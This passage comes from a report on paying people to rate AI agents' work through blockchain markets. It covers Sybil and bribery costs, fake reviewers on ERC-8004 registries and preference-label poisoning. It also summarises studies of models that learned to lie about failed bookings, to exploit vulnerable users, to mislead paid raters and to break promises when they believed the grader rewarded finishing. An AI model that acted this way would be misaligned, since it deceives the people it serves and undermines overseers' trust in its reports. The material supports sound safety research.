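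Many voters have also bet on the questions they decide. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 predictions that UMA voters had settled. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the result, and every such vote matched the voter's bet. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five, so the two newspapers probably used different samples or definitions. Someone who sincerely expects "yes" may both bet on it and vote for it, so a matching vote doesn't prove dishonesty, but it adds little independent evidence.

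The sums in dispute have since grown. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a US-Iran peace deal was disputed over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Whether an agent was "too pushy" is also a matter of interpretation, and there is even less public evidence to check the answer against.

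Spreading the tokens more widely would not necessarily help. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that bribing a majority of a blockchain's miners can be cheaper when each has only a small share. Suppose a false verdict would wipe $1 million off the value of a market's tokens. A single holder of 51% would lose $510,000 and want at least that much as a bribe. If 1,000 people held equal shares, each would lose $1,000. But if each saw only a 1% chance that their own vote would decide the result, their expected loss from voting falsely would be $10, and an attacker could bribe 501 of them for about $5,000.

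### Copied scores on Bittensor

Voting by stake can also reward raters who don't evaluate anything. Bittensor's validators earn more when their scores for miners are close to the consensus, in which larger stakes count for more. Because the scores were public, some validators copied them instead of evaluating any work, which looks on the chain like agreement among independent judges.

Bittensor responded with a form of commit-reveal that keeps new scores hidden for a while, so copiers see only old ones. This works if the scores change quickly. On a subnet for human ratings, the best raters might stay the best for months, so last week's scores would still be a good guess at the current ones.

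### What the defences cost honest raters

Random assignment is probably the defence that burdens honest raters least. They can't choose work they know well and may have to wait for a suitable task, but they don't have to risk money or reveal who they are.

If reputation is slow to earn, colluders have to spend time building it. By default, each vote in *TRUST* moves a rater's reputation a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0. A newcomer starting from 0 gets 90% of the way to their long-run level after about 22 items, which takes less than four hours at ten minutes each. An attacker could easily put in that time, and one dishonest vote would then lower a reputation of 0.70 only to 0.63. If each vote moved reputation a hundredth of the way instead, the newcomer would need about 229 items, or 38 hours. Honest newcomers would have to work those hours at a disadvantage, while an attacker could have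 a chatbot do the rating or buy an established account.

A market could also accept ratings only from people who have paid for and used the agent. This stops strangers from rating it, but honest users have to link a purchase to a public account. The rule works better against rivals than against developers rating their own agents. A rival has to pay a competitor for a real service before leaving a bad rating, while a developer who buys a $200 booking service from its own agent gets back everything except the fees. At 3%, each false rating costs $6. The rule suits ratings used for reputation more than those used for training, because people paid to compare two saved trajectories have never used the agent.

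Appeals work well with random assignment. If a group has 30% of the pool, about 98% of the five-person panels it controls still include at least one honest rater who could object. But raters need a reason to appeal. If an appeal takes ten minutes of work worth $2 and a $20 bond that is lost if the appeal fails, a rater with an 80% chance of winning needs a prize of at least $7.50 to break even. Appeals can also delay results. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a UMA vote takes 48 to 96 hours, although only about 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute. If the same share of ratings went to an expert for ten minutes at $50 an hour, the cost averaged over all items would be about 12 cents each.

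Who hears an appeal matters more than how many rounds there are. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) criticises UMA because it has no independent way to correct a manipulated vote. In the paper's design, anyone who believes a vote was wrong can post a bond and send the case to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stakes of the voters responsible and use them to compensate the victims. The protocol accepts a market for voting only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the potential gain from a false result. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, 99% of accepted markets needed no more than about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters, under the middle assumption about the cost of checking the facts.

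A ratings market could also use a trusted reviewer, but $120 is far too much for a judgement that normally costs $10. The attacker's gain is also harder to estimate. Liu, Yang and colleagues can estimate it from the money in the market, but nobody publishes what a biased AI travel agent is worth to a hotel group. Suppose it is worth $200,000 and takes 1,500 corrupted comparisons, or about $133 each. Three bribed raters with $100 stakes would lose $300 if they were certain to be caught, which is more than the $133 gain and enough to deter them. If the reviewer checks only one comparison in ten, their expected loss falls to $30, which is less than the gain.

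### Verified people

Proof of personhood is meant to stop Sybil attacks directly by checking that each account belongs to a different person. People might show an identity document, have their eyes scanned or get others to vouch for them. Honest raters give up some privacy, and those without documents or access to a scanner may be shut out. The check also doesn't establish whether the verified person is the one doing the rating. If people rent out their accounts for $10 a month, renting 39 for a month costs $390, which is more than the $16 in lost interest but still affordable for a hotel group.

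Some designs take this problem as solved. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it may keep running. Supporters and objectors each contribute a special currency, and if support is strong enough, the agent receives a limited budget of computing power. The design governs an agent already in use and does not train it. The strength of each side is

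(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. The formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)², or 100. One objector who gives 36 has a strength of only 36, so the agent may run even though the objector contributed more than all the supporters together.

Chandra and colleagues assume every participant is a verified, distinct human, and leave it to an outside system to resist fake identities and collusion. Without such a system, their design has the same weakness as square-root voting. If the objector splits the 36 units evenly among three accounts, the strength becomes (3 × √12)², or 108, and the objectors overtake the supporters. The objector could get the same result by giving three real people 12 units each to contribute, and proof of personhood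 would not detect it.

According to the paper, the design suits agents with a definable community and outcomes that someone can check, such as an agent that allocates electricity on a local grid. Personal assistants are a poor fit because each serves one person, so the hotel agent would probably not qualify. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but people still have to judge whether it caused harm. Chandra and colleagues let anyone affected challenge that judgment and appeal to a slower, more trusted process.

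They regard a different threat as the main unsolved problem. Even if every voter is real, unpaid and sincere, the agent might win them over by persuading them or by behaving well only while it builds a reputation.

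## What happened when ratings of agents were put on public blockchains?

Most of the attacks in the previous section are worked examples, but researchers have looked for real ones in the registries of ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for rating AI agents, which went live on 29 January 2026. Its reviewers can be people or software, and their ratings are meant to inform buyers about an agent's reputation. Studies of ERC-8004 don't show anyone training an agent on these ratings, so they offer only indirect evidence about a market for training data.

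### The registries and their rules

ERC-8004 has three registries, each a smart contract that keeps a public list. The identity registry gives an agent a number and an owner, and can link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry holds the ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by people who stake tokens and run the job again. It was not yet in use on the main networks in May 2026. A traveller, or the traveller's software assistant, could find the hotel agent in the identity registry, read its ratings in the reputation registry, hire it and then rate it.

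In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft of the ERC-8004 standard in *ERC-8004*, and Ethereum's standards site has a later draft. Its writers come from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the notes to a copy of the contracts. The writers changed the rating rules at least twice before the launch.

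| | First draft, August 2025 | Later draft | Live version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rate an agent | Another registered agent, with the rated agent's permission | Any person or agent with the rated agent's signed permission | Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators |
| What a rating is | An optional number in a file kept off the chain | A score from 0 to 100 on the chain | Almost any number, positive or negative, with optional labels |
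| Who calculates an average | Outside services | The contract or outside services | The contract, for reviewers the reader lists, or outside services |

Under both drafts, an agent gave a customer permission to rate it when it accepted a job. The agent could not withdraw permission later because, according to a reply in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, it would have had a reason to do so after every bad rating. Requiring permission made it hard for a rival to post false criticism. But it did little to stop false praise, because an agent's owner could grant permission to any number of accounts that the owner secretly controlled. The owner could also refuse permission to customers who seemed likely to complain.

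The permission rule was still in the text in autumn 2025, when someone in the *ERC-8004* thread asked how the contract would check the signature, but it was gone by the launch. The most likely reason is in another post there, whose author argued that the rule did not stop fake accounts and "merely inhibits feedback instead of improving its quality", and also wanted to drop the compulsory score. Without the rule, unhappy customers can complain freely, but rivals who have never used the agent can complain too.

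### More than 150,000 ratings, mostly without evidence

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a June 2026 study by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, covers every rating on Ethereum and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
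| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers can attach a file that identifies the payment or task a rating refers to, but hardly any do. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an Ethereum rating from 6 February 2026 that gives an agent 100 for "privacy". Its comment, "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments", is about the standard rather than the agent. Quicknode's site also marks the entry "hash mismatch", which normally means that the attached file doesn't match the fingerprint on the chain.

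An honest customer may not bother to attach a file, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of dollar-token payment that many agents accept. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service. But many rated agents gave customers little to judge. When the researchers checked, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base (41%) had no link to a description file.

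The ratings also measure different things. More than 700 ratings on Base record an agent's revenue, averaging about $1,600, and others use 1 and 0 for yes and no. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others apparently out of 100. Averaging a 5 out of 5 with a 90 out of 100 gives 47.5, which makes a well-liked agent look mediocre.

### How the researchers flagged fake reviewers

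A new blockchain account usually needs a little of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever sent that first payment, then to the sender's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source as likely participants in a Sybil attack. If one account funds 39 new accounts and all 39 rate the hotel agent, the method flags all 39. The method also connects accounts across the three blockchains.

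Accounts funded from the same source may belong to different people. Two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet. An employer may fund its staff's accounts, and an app may give new users enough to cover their first fees. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers could be unrelated customers of one exchange.

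The few ratings with payment proofs add to this doubt. On Base, the method flags 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, because the contract doesn't check it. However, 669 of the 770 proofs point to payments that are on the blockchain. Reviewers may have copied other people's payments or paid an agent of their own, but the method may also have flagged real customers. The payments don't show whether the reviewers were real customers, because all but one went to a shared holding account that pays agents later, and the transfers don't identify the agent that earned the money.

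The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in one 24-hour period. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never did anything again. Unrelated customers of an exchange could share a funder, but they would not behave like this. The main method can also miss fake reviewers, because it ignores money sent through smart contracts, which is how the 80 accounts were funded.

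Flagged reviewers didn't always inflate scores. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by about 9 on BSC. A group that gives nearly every agent a 70 is probably not promoting a particular one, and may just want the registry to look busy. The pattern on Ethereum looks more deliberate, because flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a working description and a service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall.

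### One busy account on Ethereum

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which their owners registered within eight hours on launch day. About ten weeks later, 628 of these agents had received a total of 980 ratings from 197 accounts. One automated account had written 645 of the ratings (65.8%), mostly about whether an agent was running or could be trusted. Only 13 accounts had rated more than one agent. Liu publishes a list of unusual patterns for other researchers to use but does not judge which ratings are fake.

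One account that automatically checks whether agents respond could make Ethereum look healthier than it is in Xiong and colleagues' results. It rated 576 agents, more than a third of the 1,559 with ratings on Ethereum by May. The checks may be honest, and a single account is not a Sybil attack. But if the funding method didn't flag the account, all 576 agents would keep at least one rating after the suspected fakes were removed. That may partly explain why only 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum lost all their ratings, compared with 86.8% on Base. The ratings left after filtering are therefore not necessarily customers' opinions.

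OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also analyzes Ethereum, using data up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no reviewer, and another 4% had exactly one. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that 4.8% of Ethereum's registered agents had a rating. OB-David also found that agents rarely rated one another and that most ratings came from ordinary accounts. A program can run an ordinary account, so people didn't necessarily write these ratings. A reader commenting on the post suggested that agents may evaluate each other elsewhere without recording it on Ethereum.

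### Ten ratings for three cents

A plain average gives an attacker a cheap target. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone wants to raise the average to t by adding ratings of 100. After k new ratings, the average is (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

If the hotel agent has ten ratings that average 80, an attacker can raise the average to 90 by posting 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 ratings of 100. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting a rating at $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum, so the attack would cost 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum. Raising the average from 80 to 95 would take 30 ratings of 100.

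Most agents would need fewer ratings of 100 because they have few existing ratings to outweigh. Among ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each chain would need one more rating of 100 to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, would need five or fewer.

These calculations assume a maximum score of 100, but the live contract allows values up to 10³⁸. A single rating of 190 would therefore raise the hotel agent's average to 90, since (800 + 190)/11 = 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would cut its average to zero.

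Most agents also had little to gain. Among Base agents with attributable payments, the median total received was $0.70, which is still about 259 times the cost of a rating. The true totals may be higher because the researchers left out payments they couldn't assign to one agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, or an average that drops the highest and lowest scores. Either method would stop the single rating of −155,000 from dominating the score. But if ten honest reviewers each gave the hotel agent 80 and one person posted ten ratings of 100, the median would rise to 90, the same as the mean. Neither method protects an agent's score when one person can post as many ratings as everyone else combined.

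### Leaving the filtering to others

Buyers were not meant to rely on a plain average of every rating. A later draft of the standard, on Ethereum's site, warns that fake accounts could inflate an agent's reputation even with signed permission. It describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, while other services are expected to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The live contract calculates an average only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers.

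An advantage of public ratings is that outsiders can examine them. Xiong and colleagues could trace the 20 busy accounts on BSC because both the ratings and the funding were public, and few companies allow such close scrutiny of their review systems. But a buyer still needs a trustworthy list of reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to judge reviewers don't exist yet. CryptoSlate points out that whoever runs the best filters could become a new gatekeeper. Buyers would then depend on the sort of middleman the registry was supposed to make unnecessary.

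Xiong and colleagues want the shared contracts to do more of this work. They suggest that the next version should:

- hide registrations that don't lead to a working agent;
- give each label a fixed unit and range;
- limit how much one reviewer can influence a score, since one account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times;
- require evidence of a payment or task, or at least count ratings without it separately;
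- make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example through stakes;
- treat accounts with the same funding as one reviewer, and stop owners from rating their agents through accounts they have funded.

Exchanges make it difficult to group reviewers by the source of their funds. If the contract treats everyone who withdrew money from one exchange as a single reviewer, thousands of honest customers will share one vote. If it exempts exchanges, an attacker can fund each fake account with a separate withdrawal. At $1 a withdrawal, ten ratings would cost about $10 instead of 3 cents. The higher cost would protect an agent that earns 70 cents, but not one whose recommendations matter to a hotel group.

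Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's team and revised the paper in response to its comments. The improvements they mention are in separate projects, not the shared rules. One modified version of the contracts limits scores to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains so that a penalty on one would carry over to the others. Chain.Love's notes mention a coming revision of the validation registry but describe the same open rules for ratings.

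### How much applies to a training market?

The Sybil percentages are a poor guide to the share of fake raters in a paid training market. ERC-8004's reviewers choose which agents to rate and put down no deposit. A training market could assign trajectories at random and require a deposit. The operator of the 80 accounts on Base could not then have chosen which agents they rated, and a deposit of $100 per account would have locked up $8,000. But a training market also pays raters, which ERC-8004 doesn't, and this gives people a reason to open extra accounts even if they don't care which agent wins.

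A training market can easily avoid the mixed scales because all its raters answer the same question about the same files, and its contract can reject any answer that isn't on the list, as Dehouche and Blythman's does. Raters also don't need to supply evidence of what they are rating, because the market assigns the task and can link each answer to the right trajectory.

Accounts would also be cheap to open in a training market, so a market without a deposit or an identity check would be as exposed as ERC-8004 to people rating from many accounts. Public records would help outsiders look for suspicious groups of accounts afterwards, but by then the developer might already have trained on their answers.

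The existing ERC-8004 registries contain very little free training data. Across the three chains, 853 ratings, about 0.5% of the total, name a payment or task, and only 57 of these remain after excluding flagged reviewers. Even those 57 may not include a trajectory for a reward model to learn from. These results don't show that people would judge trajectories badly if a market gave them the files and paid them to read them.

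A training market could still use the funding check, provided it allowed for mistakes. Putting raters with the same funder on different panels would be safer than taking their stakes, because two strangers who happened to use the same exchange would only end up rating different trajectories.

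## What does bad feedback do to an agent trained on it?

Some bad ratings will get past any defences and into the training data. The harm they do depends on how many there are and whether their errors point in the same direction.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer attempt A, which leaves the membership box alone, to attempt B. If tired raters click the wrong button a fifth of the time, A's share falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 points, but A stays ahead. More ratings also make the result more certain, reducing the standard error of that 68% from about 4.7 percentage points with 100 ratings to 0.5 with 10,000.

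Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share. They may share one because they all asked the same chatbot, or because most of them skim and choose whichever attempt ends with a warmer message to the customer. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the features that sway raters, and notes that length and formatting are easier to correct for than flattery.

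Raters' standards can also drift together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of AI models that stayed the same over time. Among more than 700,000 English-language votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. A developer comparing the hotel agent's scores from January and June might conclude that the agent had got worse when only the raters had changed. Side-by-side comparisons are less affected because harsher standards apply to both attempts.

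Deliberate corruption can do more damage with fewer ratings because the attacker chooses where the errors go. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons involve a membership box. If a hotel group reverses 150 of those, it changes only 1.5% of the dataset but three-quarters of the comparisons the reward model uses to learn about memberships.

An attacker may be able to distort training using only honest ratings. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* with ratings people had already given. They used people's past judgements to decide who should rate which item, while keeping each person's workload and the number of raters per item the same. In one experiment on the safety of chatbot answers, steering the assignments raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%. In another, the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

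In a similar experiment on videos of road hazards, steering was less effective when a rule that ignored past judgements decided some of the assignments. A blockchain could help, since a smart contract can publish the rule in advance and outsiders can check that the market followed it.

### Why training magnifies mistakes

Training selects for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the agent makes N attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model overrates 1% of attempts so badly that they always beat the rest, the developer keeps a bad attempt 1% of the time when N is 1 and 47% of the time when N is 64 (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because each round makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

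Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how feedback can amplify a harmless-looking habit. They prepared a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The judge, another language model, preferred the better answers and did not favour the word. But a comparison records only which answer won, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for both quality and the word. After training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N sampling with 16 attempts raised it to 60%.

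Human judges showed much the same pattern of preferences. Hahm and colleagues also found that best-of-N sampling amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. The existing defences they tried either left much of the bias in place or made the answers worse.

The link between quality and bias was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise by themselves. The bias did not grow when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. But the hotel agent could easily have a similar problem. If it ticks the membership box mostly in attempts that are otherwise quick and tidy, honest raters who don't notice the tick will prefer those attempts, and training will make the agent tick the box more often.

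### How much corruption can a reward model take?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of human preferences and trained two small reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the other with 2 billion. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Halving the larger model's gap required reversing about 33%.

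Developers often test a reward model by measuring how often it picks the answer that people preferred, but this accuracy barely reflected the damage. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. When half were reversed, best-of-N sampling did no better than picking an answer at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as N increased.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a problem for a ratings market because people are most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

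Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal these mistakes. Wu also had 50 people choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some justified the rejected answer in detail. A written reason doesn't prove that a rater had a firm preference.

A targeted attack is a harsher test than random reversals. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier work in which reversing 0.3% of preference labels, or 30 in a set of 10,000 comparisons, was enough to manipulate a model, and adding 0.5% of corrupted data planted a hidden harmful behaviour. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant to attack.

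Other work suggests that some attacks need much more data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. It also cites a method that misleads training by reversing only a small, carefully chosen set of existing labels. An attacker's chances depend on what they can change and how narrow their goal is, so no single percentage of corruption is safe.

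According to the same paper, most defences for models trained on a fixed dataset deal with random noise, and few deal with deliberate attacks. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the features of each comparison to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong, instead of assuming the same error rate for every label. This could help with close calls, but an attacker can also reverse the labels on comparisons that look easy.

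*RLTHF* (2025) takes a more direct approach and reverses labels that don't match a model's predictions. It reversed 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another, and models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. In the hotel example, though, the same method could reverse the label from the one rater who noticed the box.

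### When approval becomes the target

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company started withdrawing the update four days later.

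OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update for which the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard tests, and most users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

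User feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 families of open models through training. Most already gave in to users' opinions before the stage at which developers typically use human feedback, and later training sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened this tendency.

Training on users' reactions can also penalise good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The resulting reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely react to a refusal with "love". Meta's researchers therefore combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Paid raters have an advantage here, since flattery aimed at a traveller is less likely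 to sway a stranger reading the trajectory.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

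The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In a separate setting where people discussed personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so an average score would hide the behaviour.

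Raters who see the whole trajectory could catch the booking lie, because the trajectory would include the error message. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person.

Whether a larger model is safer can depend on its task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when they played a life coach, but more when they gave general advice or discussed politics. Most standard safety tests failed to predict which models would exploit these users.

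*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training can teach a model to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training, then trained each version further on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

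In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so ordinary testing could have overstated its honesty. The grader was software, so the result may not carry over to human raters. If it does, the hotel agent might leave the box alone only when it expects someone to read the trajectory.

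### Careful raters can be fooled

The payment rules in earlier sections give raters a reason to look carefully and report what they see, but the rules can't help when a careful rater misses a flaw.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), paid raters judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. They earned more for correct verdicts: $3 instead of $1.50 for a passage, and up to $9 for a program. The model barely got better at either task, but raters approved its work more often and made more mistakes:

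| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. The models in the study were small and are now old, and raters might have done better with more time. But the raters were paid to be right, and they were still easier to fool after the model was trained.

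People also miss errors in the work of newer agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the error.

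An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. Planted questions might therefore keep honest raters alert as well as catch careless ones, though these numbers are small.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that set out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they felt more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Earlier in the project, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

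### Can AI or software help the rater?

AI help sometimes improves people's judgement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when they consulted a single AI adviser. A ratings market could have one model argue that the hotel agent did well and another look for problems.

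AI assistants that help raters have weaknesses too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sent people the factual claims on which an AI system was least confident, and the system did significantly worse than people on those claims. Its advice would therefore be least reliable on the claims where people most need help. In Wu's experiments, most AI judges abandoned a choice they had just made when someone pressed them to, so a rater could talk an assistant out of a correct warning.

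Automated judges also struggle to assess agents' long tasks. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested 11 judges on long computer tasks and found that they had trouble spotting subtle failures in work that looked complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automated evaluators with human labels on whether agents had followed company policy. The evaluators matched the labels 60% to 67% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have matched them 69% of the time. The human labellers also found these questions hard.

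Simple software works better when the developer knows what to look for. A program could compare the customer's memberships before and after the hotel task and flag any new one, without having to interpret the trajectory. As with written criteria, the developer would still need raters to find problems that nobody thought to check for.

### Could an agent pay or persuade its own raters?

Many agents on blockchains have wallets, and in an open market an agent that can send tokens could in principle pay the people who rate it. There seems to be no documented case of an agent doing this to influence its own training.

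Persuasion is the more likely danger because it needs no money. Raters read text that the agent wrote, so a closing message such as "I checked the terms and accepted no extras" could lead them to skip checking the step where the agent ticked the box. The agent wouldn't have to plan this, because training will make such messages more common if attempts that include them score higher. Training similarly made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' study.

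An agent would need to know who the raters were to pay them. Public records could help by showing which accounts rate often and how they have voted, so raters would lose some of the protection that Williams and colleagues described. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 searched for or read the program that graded them in up to a third of attempts. Looking up a rater's account would be a similar step for an agent with internet access.

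An agent could also buy ratings because someone gave it a badly worded instruction to improve its reputation. At the prices on Base, it could post hundreds for a few dollars, though these would normally affect its reputation and not its training.

Developers can make all this harder with little effort. They can give the agent test money during training and keep rater assignments secret until the votes are in. Raters could also judge the log of the agent's actions before seeing its closing message. None of these steps would protect raters against a misleading note the agent wrote mid-task.

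### Checks before training

A developer can first have trusted experts judge a sample of the same trajectories, and keep their answers out of the training data. At $50 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, 200 comparisons would cost about $1,670. If the market agreed with the experts 80% of the time, the standard error of that rate would be 2.8 percentage points. A sample this size would reveal a badly corrupted market, but not the 0.9-point drop in accuracy that Wu measured with 10% of labels reversed.

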